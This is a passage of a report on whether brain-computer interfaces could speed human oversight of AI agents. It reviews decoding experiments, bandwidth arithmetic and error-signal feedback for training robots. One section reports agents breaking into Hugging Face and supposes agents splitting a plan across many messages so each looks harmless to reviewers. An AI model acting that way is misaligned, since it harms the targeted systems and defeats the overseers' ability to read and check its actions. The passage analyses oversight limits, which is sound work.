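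Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* puts a number on the missing activity. Paradromics makes brain implants, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It counts 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each and samples them 10 times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This calculation unrealistically assumes that all the joints move independently, that every position is equally likely, and that each position can change completely every tenth of a second. It also counts every change of posture, whereas Zheng and Meister count only those that matter to the task. So 465 is better understood as the rate needed to describe a moving body under generous assumptions than as a measure of how fast anyone makes decisions.

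Paradromics makes a better argument for high data rates when it distinguishes completing a task from experiencing it. A paralysed person may want to feel a ball leave their hand, and telling a robot to throw it is a poor substitute. High data rates could be well worth having to provide that experience. But an overseer can understand an agent's work well enough to judge it without experiencing it.

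### Whether thought runs faster than behaviour

A more serious objection for oversight is that all these measurements rely on bodily responses, such as speaking, pressing a key or turning a cube, to show what someone has perceived. If the brain formed plans or judgements much faster than the body could express them, behaviour might never show it, and a BCI could in principle read them directly. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, accepts that this is possible and says that how fast the brain forms them is an empirical question.

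In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister answers that early perception also runs at about 10 bits per second, so the fingers and the voice are not a tight bottleneck. The cube and card results partly support him, but the highest rates in the table, for reading and object recognition, come from tasks that also need little movement. This suggests that people may take in information a few times faster than they type. Even a fivefold gain would be useful to an overseer, but it would barely narrow the gap between people and computers that Musk describes. Behaviour alone can't rule out a much faster inner stream, but it is presumably up to those who want to build a device around it to show that it exists.

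Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, offers indirect reasons to doubt that such a stream is orders of magnitude faster. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the timing of their brain rhythms changed very little. One proposed explanation is that this timing has to match the speed of the muscles, whose basic proteins also changed little. A brain that developed to control a body at its present speed may not have needed to form intentions a thousand times faster. This is suggestive at best, since abstract thought need not match the speed of muscles.

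Jiang also explains how so few bits can produce complicated behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few high-level choices a second, such as which face to turn, and relies on trained movements and the sense of touch for the rest. Language works similarly because the speaker and listener already share so much context. An overseer who tells an agent to undo yesterday's changes conveys very few bits, yet the agent may have to reverse thousands of operations. A low rate of output therefore doesn't mean weak control, provided the agent understands and obeys the instruction.

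### Recorded, decoded and confirmed

Jiang's main contribution is to separate three quantities that people often call "bandwidth":

- **Interface capacity** is how much neural activity a device can record or stimulate, which depends on such things as the number of electrodes and their resolution.
- **Decodable states** are the distinct brain states that a system can recognise in those recordings, such as a word the person is preparing or a rise in fatigue.
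- **Confirmed expression** is what the person selects, recognises as their own and authorises the system to send.

A large gain in the first may produce a smaller gain in the second and hardly any in the third. Extra electrodes can make a decoder more accurate, and a decoder that predicts the user's next word can save them several selections, but the person still has to decide what they mean. Jiang expects large gains at first and strong diminishing returns later. This is his judgement, as his article is a Perspective with no new data.

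High-capacity recording can still be useful. Jiang points out that brain activity is so noisy and widely distributed that a device may need to record an enormous amount of data to recover a few bits reliably. A thousand electrodes might be justified because they raise the accuracy of a stop command from 90% to 99.9%, even if the overseer gives the command no faster.

In oversight, whether a BCI acts on a decoded state or waits for the person to confirm it is partly a question of who is responsible. Jiang notes that a person may prepare an action and then cancel it, or have a word active in their language system as only one of several candidates. Similarly, an overseer may begin to object to an agent's action and then see a good reason for it. A BCI that had already stopped the agent would have enforced a judgement the overseer never made, while one that waited for confirmation would have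 lost some of its speed. One compromise is to let an unconfirmed signal pause the agent briefly while the overseer decides, which would work only when pausing is safe and causes little disruption.

Jiang is also sceptical about writing skills into the brain. Playing the piano depends on the player's own hands, muscles and sense of touch, so copying a pianist's brain activity into another person would not be enough. But an overseer mostly needs factual and conceptual knowledge, such as how a piece of software works, and Jiang explicitly leaves open whether a device could write that directly into the brain.

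### How much time a faster answer saves

Shulman's point that thinking takes longer than communicating still holds when the answer is more than a one-second button press. If a 60-second review consists of 54 seconds of reading and judging and 6 of answering, an instant answer speeds it up by a factor of

60 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.11

In general, if answering takes up a fraction p of the review and a device makes it k times faster, then

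speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computers with several processors. The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), however large k becomes. Here p is 0.1, so a device that made answers ten times faster would give a speed-up of 1.10, and an infinitely fast one would give 1.11. Software that cut the 54 seconds of reading and judging by a fifth would help more, giving a speed-up of 1.22 with no change to the time spent answering. Like any constant-factor gain, the 1.11 would be temporary if the workload kept growing.

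A BCI could save more time when the answer is long. Suppose an overseer reads for 20 seconds and then types a 40-word explanation of what the agent should do differently. At the average speed of 51 words a minute, the typing takes 47 seconds, so p is 0.7 and an instant answer would make the review 3.4 times as fast. This is the best case for a BCI that carries deliberate messages. But dictation at 160 words a minute would take only 15 seconds and make the review 1.9 times as fast without a BCI. The 3.4-fold speed-up also requires the overseer to have all 40 words in mind before starting to write, whereas people often work out what they think as they write.

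### How long it takes to read what agents write

With many agents, reading can take up almost all of an overseer's time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 on an incident the month before in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. Suppose each was 50 words long and a person read 240 words a minute, close to the ordinary speed that Zheng and Meister's figures imply:

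70,000 × 50 = 3,500,000 words

3,500,000 ÷ 240 ≈ 14,600 minutes ≈ 243 hours

That is about six working weeks for one person, with no time to think about what the messages mean. The figure of 50 words is an assumption, and since some of the items were files, the true total could be far higher. A speed reader at 700 words a minute would still need 83 hours and would understand less. Faster output from the reader would save none of this time, because even if a BCI detected the reader's alarm the moment they felt it, they would first have to reach the alarming message.

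Sending the text directly into the brain would help only if the eyes were the bottleneck, and they probably aren't. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, while reading uses fewer than 50. (People recognise pictures faster than they read, which is why researchers have tried brain signals for rapid image screening, but agents mostly communicate in text and code.)

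One person also cannot read the messages in parallel. People at a party follow one conversation and miss the others, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Thirty people could get through the 243 hours in a long working day, but each would see only a thirtieth of the messages. If the agents had spread a plan over many messages, each part might look harmless.

Reading fewer messages saves much more time than any interface could. A random 1% sample would take about 2.4 hours to read. If 100 of the 70,000 messages revealed the plan, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10 did, the chance would be about 10%. An automated monitor that picked out suspicious messages could do much better than random sampling, but the overseer would then see only the messages it flagged.

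## Experiments that decode words and commands without surgery

People steer AI through keyboards, screens and clicks, which Pugnet considers inadequate. To improve on them, a non-invasive BCI would have to carry an overseer's deliberate instructions faster or more accurately than a keyboard, and none does so yet. The most accurate one for ordinary sentences gets 39% of the words wrong, and it reaches that accuracy only while the user types on a real keyboard under a brain scanner.

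### Typing decoded from magnetic fields

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes the brain activity of people as they type. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the first version on 35 healthy, skilled typists in Spain. Each participant read a short sentence, remembered it, and typed it without seeing the letters appear. They did this for about an hour while a 306-channel MEG scanner or a 61-channel EEG cap recorded their brain activity, and five people were recorded with both. The decoder used the half-second of signal around each keystroke to predict which key the person had meant to press.

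With MEG, the decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average, ranging from 19% for the best participant to 45% for the worst. With EEG, it got 67% wrong on average and 61% for the best participant. (The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives slightly lower averages, 29% and 65%, for the version later published in a journal.) One of the better EEG results turned "la presencia de los tipos impone los retos" into "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos", which has the rhythm of Spanish but no meaning. EEG's high error rate is a problem for oversight because EEG is the method an overseer could wear at a desk.

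The decoder mostly picks up finger movements. Its wrong guesses tended to be keys close to the right one, and its internal representations separated clearly into left-hand and right-hand keys. A keyboard already records finger movements almost perfectly, so for an overseer who can type, the experiment is interesting mainly as a first step towards a device that works without typing, which it did not test.

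Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe the second version in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. They used MEG to record nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The system no longer needs to know when each keystroke happened. On average it got 39% of words wrong. *The Decoder* reports that it got 22% wrong for the best participant and decoded 28% of that person's sentences perfectly. Implants get fewer than 2% of typed words wrong, and one let two paralysed people type at up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

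Meta's own publicity leaves it unclear whether the second version works live. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls it "capable of real-time sentence decoding", while The Decoder and The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) report that it cannot yet work in real time. Removing the need for keystroke times eliminates one obstacle to live use but doesn't demonstrate that the system works live. The scanner also fills a room and, as TechSpot notes, the user has to keep still.

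Decoding is harder when people do not move. The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct sentences that people heard, also using MEG and ten hours of recordings per person. The attempt got 65.8% of characters wrong, about twice the rate of Meta's second version. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of Brain2Qwerty's accuracy comes from finger movements, which an overseer who only thinks of an instruction would not make.

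### How a language model changes the output

Brain2Qwerty combines the brain signal with a language model, a program that estimates how likely each piece of text is. The first version gave each candidate character a score:

score = log P(character | brain signal) + 5 × log P(character | preceding characters)

The first term favours characters that fit the recording, and the second favours likely Spanish. The program kept the 30 best-scoring strings as it decoded, then chose one. This works well when the signal is nearly good enough. One participant typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", and Brain2Qwerty produced the sentence they had been asked to type, "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks).

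The second version uses a larger language model, which Meta adapted to the brain data. The Decoder gives the error rates with and without it:

| Decoder | Words wrong | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 55% | 28% |
| Model of letter sequences, as in the first version | 43% | 26% |
| Full second version | 39% | 31% |

The full version gets more words right but more characters wrong. When the signal is weak, the language model still produces a fluent sentence, but it may be unrelated to what the person typed. For the participant with the worst results, "cars are not allowed on this road" became "had she not fallen down the stairs".

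Fluent mistakes are a particular problem for oversight. An AI agent can ask the overseer to repeat a garbled instruction, but neither of them has an obvious reason to check a clear instruction that the overseer never gave. Having the overseer confirm the decoded text would catch most such mistakes, though it would slow communication.

*Myovox* (2026) notes that when Meta's language model received only the decoded characters, it reduced word errors by about six percentage points. The full system, in which the model also received estimates of whole words from the MEG signal, reduced them by 16. So much of the gain probably came from information in the recording that the character decoder had missed, rather than from the language model's guessing.

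*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) measured the contributions of the language model and the brain decoder separately. The task was to reconstruct short sentences that a patient might say, with a vocabulary of 92 words, from MEG recordings of one person listening to speech. The language model alone got 73.8% of words wrong, so it guessed about a quarter of them correctly without any brain data. The brain decoder alone got 74.3% wrong, even with five recordings of each word. Together they got 36.6% wrong.

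This is an impressive gain, and it depended on the brain recordings. When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced them with noise, the combined system got 97.1% of words wrong. But the gain also depended on a prompt that mentioned patient communication. With a generic prompt, the error rate rose from 36.6% to 55.2%. The decoder was also given the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence. With one recording of each word instead of five, the error rate was 65.6%, so a user might have to repeat every word several times.

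An overseer's commands would also come from a small set, so a language model could help with them in the same way. The difficulty is that the most important commands are the rare ones. Suppose an overseer allows 99 actions out of every 100, and the software has learned this. The overseer now wants to refuse an action, and the brain signal favours "refuse" over "allow" by 3 to 1. The combined odds are

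3 × 1/99 = 1/33

so the decoder outputs "allow" with odds of 33 to 1. That is the correct bet on average, but it suppresses the refusal. Only a signal that favoured "refuse" by more than 99 to 1 would get through. A designer could make the software ignore the overseer's habits when it decodes refusals, but would then face the opposite problem of many false refusals.

### Experiments that replace the brain data with noise

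Researchers have tested whether some decoders use brain activity at all by giving them random numbers instead of brain recordings. The results undermine much of the work on turning EEG into text.

Many of those experiments used a scoring method called teacher forcing. After every guess, the evaluator gives the model the correct word before it predicts the next one. This is a reasonable way to train a language model, but nobody could use it to read a real message because it requires already knowing the message.

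*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether several models do better on EEG than on random numbers. The models were trained and tested on EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, then trained and tested again on random numbers. They were scored by BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence. With teacher forcing, one typical model scored 39.3 on EEG and 39.7 on random numbers. Without teacher forcing, it scored 13.7 and 14.2. Given EEG from someone reading a lukewarm film review, it wrote about a man's election to Congress in 1946.

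Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models and again found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise. *EEGHyena2* (2026) compared a newer decoder with a language model that received the opening words of each sentence but no EEG. The language model recovered slightly more of the remaining content words than the decoder, and every method recovered fewer than 3% of them.

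These controls don't prove that EEG contains no language. Zhang and colleagues blame the standard recordings, in which nobody reads the same sentence on different days. They made new recordings over eight days, in which participants silently recalled sentences they had just read. They then measured how well each model's output correlated with the meaning of the sentence. The correlations were 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 with noise. This difference would be evidence of a weak signal, though very far from readable text. However, for all eight models, the published noise score on the new recordings matches the one on the old recordings to the last digit. That would be a strange coincidence if Zhang and colleagues had measured both, so the comparison needs repeating.

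*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) offers other evidence in favour of EEG. Its model's output got steadily worse as the researchers mixed more noise into the EEG, and with pure noise it collapsed into repeated fragments. This shows that the model responds to its input, but not how much of its original score required EEG. Jo and colleagues' models scored just as well when trained on noise, and this one might have too.

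A subtler problem in MEG research has been that a network can use a word's length, rather than brain activity, to help guess the word. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) introduced a method that decodes all the words of a heard or read sentence together, using a three-second window of signal from the start of each word. Speech is fast, so neighbouring windows overlap. Jayalath and Parker Jones realised that a network can line up the overlapping parts and work out how long each word lasted. This narrows down the possible words, since "the" is much shorter than most nouns.

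To test how much this mattered, they replaced the MEG recording with a synthetic signal that contained no brain activity but had the same overlaps. The decoder chose the right word out of 50 in 22.0% of cases, compared with 22.3% for real MEG. When it decoded each real MEG window separately, so that it could not compare them, it was right 9.5% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. So the recordings contain information about individual words, but most of the reported accuracy came from timing.

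The mistake affects a whole line of research, including earlier work by Jayalath and Parker Jones themselves. Their paper with Landau, *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, built on the method and reported the first non-invasive result to clearly beat chance on standard measures of text. Newer figures also need careful reading. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) reports 64% accuracy, but this means that the correct word was among the decoder's top ten guesses 64% of the time. With 50 candidates, chance would be 20%.

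Brain2Qwerty holds up against this criticism. Jayalath and Parker Jones ran a similar test on the first version and found that timing explained little of its performance, and the second version doesn't use windows matched to keystrokes. Brain2Qwerty's results appear to be real, but they are limited to typing.

### Meaning decoded from blood flow

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin published the best-known fMRI decoder in 2023. Three people each listened to stories in a scanner for 16 hours, which provided enough data to predict how each person's brain would respond to a given phrase. To decode a new brain recording, the program used a language model to generate many possible continuations of the text decoded so far, then kept those whose predicted brain response best matched the real one. The decoder also worked to some extent when participants imagined telling a story or watched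 a silent film.

fMRI decoding recovers the gist of a story but very few of the exact words. The Decoder reports a word error rate of 92 to 94%. Meta's claim that Brain2Qwerty raises word accuracy from 8% to 61% presumably takes the 8% from this fMRI result, so it compares typing with listening. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* explains that the error rate is high partly because every fMRI image reflects all the words of the past several seconds. The gist may be good enough for a story, but relying on it for an instruction is dangerous because "delete the logs" and "don't delete the logs" are opposite instructions about the same thing.

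Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity—And Writes Captions for It* reports on "mind captioning", a 2025 method that uses fMRI to describe what someone sees or pictures. Tomoyasu Horikawa, who developed it in Japan, scanned six people while they watched more than 2,000 short videos. His program translates brain activity into a numerical description of meaning, then keeps changing the words of a sentence until its meaning matches that description. The captions could be used to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance.

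Mind captioning could help an overseer communicate something that is easier to picture than to describe, such as how a robot should leave a room. But most of what an overseer needs to say to a software agent has no obvious picture. The overseer would also have to lie in a scanner. Both fMRI methods seem more useful for collecting data to train an AI than for giving it orders.

### Flickering targets and AI assistants

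The fastest non-invasive way to select something is to look at it while it flickers. Each letter on the screen flickers at a slightly different frequency, and the visual part of the brain responds at the frequency of the letter the user is looking at. EEG detects this response much more reliably than it detects words.

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and their colleagues reported a speller with 40 characters in 2015. It could make a selection every second, with half a second of flicker and half a second for the user to look at the next character. If every selection is right, the usual formula for the information transfer rate gives

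log₂ 40 ÷ 1 s ≈ 5.3 bits/s

Sixty characters a minute is 12 words a minute, or 1 bit per second of English, a quarter of the average typist's rate of about 4 bits per second. The formula gives a higher figure than the typist's, but the two aren't comparable because the formula doesn't account for how predictable English is.

Flickering targets work better for a small panel of commands than for text. An overseer could choose in about a second whether to allow, pause or stop an agent. But the overseer would have to look away from the agent's work to do so, and a mouse or eye tracker would do the same job without an EEG cap.

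Imagined movement leaves the eyes free, but it is far less reliable. Lévy and colleagues cite a public benchmark in which decoders correctly identified which of four movements a person was imagining 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. At that accuracy, the formula gives only 0.11 bits per selection, out of a possible 2 bits.

An AI assistant can improve a person's control of a non-surgical interface. In 2025, Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this with four people, one of them paralysed, who wore EEG caps. They moved a cursor to targets and used a robotic arm to move blocks. The assistant used the decoded movements and camera images of the scene to infer each person's goal and help them reach it. It raised the paralysed participant's rate of hitting targets by a factor of 3.9. That participant could complete the robotic arm task only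 with the assistant's help.

The assistant works because there are few possible goals and all of them are visible to it. When a person moves a robotic arm near a block, it can infer that they probably want to pick the block up. An overseer's goals are less visible, and an objection is often a response to something the software didn't predict. Using one AI to infer whether a person wants to stop another is also somewhat circular, because if the assistant makes the same mistake as the agent, it will tend to interpret a vague signal as approval.

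### New days and new users

A decoder that works for someone may fail for the same person a day later, because electrodes move, skin contact changes, and tiredness varies. When Zhang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology compared EEG recordings of imagined sentences, the recordings were most similar when they came from the same person on the same day, less similar across days, and least similar between people. Whether the person was imagining the same sentence made only a small difference, so a decoder has to detect that difference among much larger ones unrelated to the message.

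Training a decoder on several people's recordings can make it more accurate. *Text Without Typing*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a comparison using Meta's second dataset. Decoders trained on one person's ten hours of recordings had a median word error rate of 66.5%, while training on all nine people reduced it to 47.8%. This suggests that people's brain signals for typing share patterns that a decoder can learn. But each of the nine people contributed ten hours of training data, so the comparison doesn't show how well the decoder would work for someone whose recordings weren't in the training data.

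The fMRI decoder from Texas barely beat chance when the researchers trained it on other people's brain scans. In 2025 the group reported a way to adapt it to a new person with about an hour of scanning instead of 16. An hour of scanning would be reasonable preparation for an overseer who used the decoder every day, if its output were accurate enough to be useful.

The share of people who can't use a BCI depends on the type. The Council of the EU paper estimates 15–30% for BCIs in general. BCIs that use flickering targets work for many more people. In a test that Christoph Guger and colleagues published in 2012, all but two of 53 people reached an accuracy above 80%. Brain2Qwerty's results are less reassuring for free text, because they varied greatly among its 35 participants, even though all were healthy and chosen for their typing. A company could select overseers whose signals are easy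 to decode, but these may not be the people with the best judgement.

### Whether more data can make up for a weak signal

Angle argues in *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI* that software cannot fix a BCI whose recordings lack the necessary information. He runs the implant maker Paradromics, which would profit if he were right, but the basic principle is correct. If two messages look the same in the recording, a program can only guess which one the user meant, based on which is more likely.

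Paradromics' *Why AI can’t overcome low-resolution BCI data* (2026) discusses a device that carries 1 bit per second. To produce speech at 150 words a minute with it, AI would have to predict nearly every word. Speech at that rate carries 12.5 bits per second, at about 1 bit per character, so the AI would supply 92% of the message.

It is harder to tell how much information non-invasive recordings contain. Angle distinguishes systems limited by their information from systems limited by their model, and counts a system as limited by its model if another does better with the same input. By that test, MEG decoders have been limited at least partly by their models. Meta's language model reduced word errors on the same recordings, and Jayalath and Parker Jones got better sentences from existing MEG data by training a simpler network in a different way.

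Larger datasets also help. According to *Text Without Typing*, the part of Brain2Qwerty that decodes characters got about 50% of them wrong after 20 hours of training data and about 25% wrong after 90, a drop of about 11 percentage points per doubling of the data. This trend has to slow before about 400 hours, when the error rate would reach zero, but Meta's researchers ran out of data before they saw it slow down. Meta suggests that more data alone could further narrow the gap with implants.

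Earlier evidence was weaker. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* found only a weak trend with the amount of data per person and no consistent effect of dataset size, and its method also had the timing problem. The Decoder reports that Brain2Qwerty performed almost as well with half its sensors, which could support Angle. This result is encouraging for building smaller scanners, but it also suggests that the extra sensors record little new information. So more data seems likely to make MEG decoders considerably better, but nobody knows where the improvement will stop.

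### Comparison with keyboard, speech and wristband

| Method | Performance | Equipment | Preparation by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | About 160 words a minute | Microphone | None |
| Keyboard | 51 words a minute on average | Keyboard | Most people have already learned |
| Meta's wristband | About 21 words a minute | Wristband | None |
| EEG, flickering targets | Up to about 12 words a minute | Cap and screen | A short calibration |
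| EEG, imagined movement | 43% correct among four options | Cap | Calibration and practice |
| EEG, typing | 67% of characters wrong; no live output | Cap and keyboard | About an hour |
| MEG, typing | 39% of words wrong; no live output | Room-sized scanner and keyboard | Ten hours |
| fMRI, heard stories | 92–94% of words wrong | Room-sized scanner | 16 hours |

Meta's wristband is probably the most useful comparison, because it was designed for healthy people who want a new way to control a computer. It detects the electrical activity of muscles in the forearm, which is far stronger than anything EEG can pick up. Meta's researchers reported in 2025 that people could write with it at 20.9 words a minute by moving a hand as if holding a pen. They trained the decoder on data from thousands of people, so a new user can start without calibration. The wristband won't work for someone whose paralysis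 leaves no muscle signal, as Angle points out, but most overseers would not have that problem.

The wristband is still slower than a keyboard, but an overseer could use it while walking or when a keyboard is out of reach. Muscle signals might also allow silent speech. *Myovox* describes a decoder that reads speech from facial muscles, trained on 9,660 sentences from one healthy person. If it works for other people, an overseer could dictate silently in a shared office without a brain recording.

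## Experiments that use the brain's reaction to errors to correct an AI

When someone sees a machine make a mistake, their brain reacts within about half a second, whether or not they mean to report it. EEG can often detect this reaction, whereas keyboards, microphones and wristbands carry only what a person decides to send. Researchers have used the reaction to correct robots and train AI systems. Of all BCI experiments, these come closest to oversight, because most of them record people watching a machine and judging what it does.

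### The error-related potential

Neuroscientists call the reaction an error-related potential, or ErrP. It is a short sequence of voltage changes, strongest over the front and middle of the scalp. It begins within about 0.1 seconds when people make their own mistake. If they are watching a machine, the main waves come roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after they see the error.

An ErrP measures only a few microvolts, and other brain activity often produces larger waves at the same time. Neuroscientists traditionally average recordings of dozens of mistakes so that the unrelated activity cancels out. But when a machine has to be corrected right after a mistake, only one recording of that mistake is available, so a classifier has to find the ErrP without averaging.

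Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They filtered the EEG to keep waves of 1 to 20 cycles per second and cut it into two-second segments, each aligned with a robot's action and labelled "error" or "no error". They then trained EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, on these segments. It learns which patterns over time and across electrodes distinguish errors from correct actions. For each new segment, EEGNet outputs the probability p that the segment contains an ErrP.

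A system can use this probability to stop or reverse the machine whenever p is high. It can also use it for reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. Kim, Shin and Lee set

reward = 1 − p

so an action that seems to have provoked an ErrP earns close to 0, and one that doesn't earns close to 1.

Training an AI works with a much less accurate decoder than stopping its individual actions does. Suppose a decoder flags 80% of mistakes but also 20% of correct actions. A single flag is weak evidence, and an overseer who wants to stop an irreversible action gets only one reading. But if the AI tries each kind of action 20 times during training, a mistaken one will get about 16 flags and a correct one about 4, which is a large enough difference to learn from.

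### Early experiments with robots and games

In 2017 Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used ErrPs to correct Baxter, an industrial robot, as it chose between two objects. A person in an EEG cap watched, and when the decoder detected an ErrP, the robot switched to the other object. If people saw the robot respond wrongly to their first reaction, they produced another ErrP, which could make the decoding much more accurate. Because there were only two objects, an ErrP was enough to identify the right one. An AI agent usually has far more options, so an ErrP could stop it but could not identify what it should do instead.

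Duo Xu and colleagues used simple navigation games instead of robots in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). The AI learned faster when observers' ErrPs contributed to its reward. A decoder trained on one game also worked on others, which is encouraging for oversight because nobody can record a person's reaction to every possible mistake in advance.

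The newer experiments use more complicated tasks, but the researchers don't report connecting a person's live brain signals to an AI that learns from them. They replayed old recordings, predicted the brain's response from images, simulated the person, or built a decoder without using it to train an AI.

### Robot arms that learn from replayed brain signals

Kim, Shin and Lee, at Korea University, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The EEG data came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot. They tested the EEG decoder on each person after training it on the other 11. For most people it was right 70–90% of the time, though for some it was barely better than chance.

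Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of reward. One arm received only a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for collisions, and it never succeeded in the last third of training. Another also received a hand-designed reward for staying close to the best path, and it succeeded 54% of the time. The arm with the ErrP reward succeeded 39% of the time. Kim and colleagues call the last two results comparable, although 39% is more than a quarter lower than 54%. It is still a large improvement on zero. The decoder needed no training data from the person whose signals it read.

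However, the 12 people never watched the simulated arm. They had reacted to a different robot making different mistakes. Each movement of the simulated arm was matched with an "error" or "no error" recording, but Kim and colleagues don't explain how the recording was chosen. If a program chose it by comparing the arm's movement with the best path, then the program determined what counted as a mistake, and the EEG added only realistic noise. The experiment would then be a useful test of how much noise the training can tolerate, but poor evidence that a person's brain can teach a robot.

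Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings to test how much weight the brain signal should get. Their reward was

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where α is the weight. When the decoder is completely unsure, p is 0.5 and the brain signal adds nothing. Without brain signals the arm succeeded 22% of the time. This rose to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at a weight of 0.5, so too much brain feedback was worse than none. The likely reason is that the arm was learning from the decoder's mistakes.

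At a weight of 0.5 the arm also had the fewest collisions, averaging 1.86 compared with 2.54 without brain signals. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that heavy brain feedback might suit tasks where safety matters most. But collisions varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be due to chance. An arm that attempts less also has fewer opportunities to hit anything.

The best weight also seems to depend on the set-up. In a master's thesis on the July experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the best results with 0.7. The thesis uses a different reward formula and shorter training, so the results don't contradict each other. To find the right weight, a designer has to measure how well the AI does at each one, which requires a way of recognising good behaviour that doesn't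 depend on the brain signal.

Replaying recordings also avoids a practical problem. In the experiment on weights, the arm received a new value of p at each of 250,000 steps. A live observer could not react separately to every step of a moving arm. If each reaction needed its own two-second segment, one training run would take

250,000 × 2 s = 500,000 s ≈ 139 hours

of watching. A live system would have to collect far fewer reactions and make each count for more.

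*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a control that would help with all such experiments. It compares a system that receives the correct EEG with one that receives EEG from randomly mismatched moments. If the mismatched EEG helps just as much, the gain did not come from the person's judgement. The two robot-arm experiments compare the brain-based reward with other rewards but not with a shuffled version of the same reward, so it is hard to know how much the brain contributed, as with the decoders of text from EEG.

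### Blood flow as a slower signal

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used fNIRS instead of EEG. Twenty-five people wore a headband that measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain while they watched an AI move a block with a robot arm, land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, or steer a bird between pipes in the game Flappy Bird. The AI sometimes switched from good actions to bad ones, and the researchers tested whether a decoder could detect the change from the blood oxygen measurements. In other sessions, the participants controlled the robot or the game themselves.

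Santaniello and colleagues measured the decoder with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases the decoder finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Averaged over the tasks, the decoder scored 67% at distinguishing good performance from bad, where guessing would give 50%. With three levels of performance, it scored 46%, where guessing would give 33%.

These scores come from decoders trained on data from the same people they were tested on. For new people, the two-level scores ranged from 44% to 54%, about the same as guessing. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised them to between 52% and 57%. An overseer would therefore need to provide personal training data, and this decoder would still be only slightly better than guessing.

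The labels are also a problem because they recorded how well the AI was doing, not what the person thought of it. A participant who didn't realise that the AI was failing still contributed an example of "bad performance". Santaniello and colleagues also note that the signal lags by 5 to 7 seconds. That delay might be acceptable for feedback on a long piece of work, but in the game the bird may have hit a pipe by then. The team proposes a system that would train an AI on these signals but hasn't yet tested one.

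Participants described watching the AI play Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird as "boring", which Santaniello and colleagues think may have slightly weakened the results. This is worrying for oversight, where a person may have to watch for much longer than the two to five minutes each session lasted.

### A driving AI trained on predicted brain responses

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) remove the need for anyone to wear an electrode cap while the AI learns. They recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality, each wearing 64 electrodes on their head, but excluded 12 for motion sickness or for not being engaged enough in the task. In the main task, participants followed a car that repeatedly braked without warning.

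Zhuang and colleagues measured an EEG response called the P3, a positive wave that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. It isn't an ErrP in the usual sense, since the drivers were reacting to another car rather than to an AI's mistake. The researchers then trained a network to predict, from images of the road, whether the driver would show a strong P3. The network was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

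The driving AI then learned in a simulator without live EEG. It lost 100 points for a collision, and up to one point at each step if the network predicted a strong brain response to the scene. This second penalty can apply in a dangerous situation before a crash, whereas an ErrP occurs only after a mistake.

The brain-based penalty improved the AI's driving. The driving score combines the distance completed with a penalty for collisions, up to a maximum of 100. In the braking task, the AI scored 79 with the brain-based penalty, while the same type of AI scored 16 without it. In a separate task, turning left through traffic, the scores were 57 with the brain-based penalty and 45 without it.

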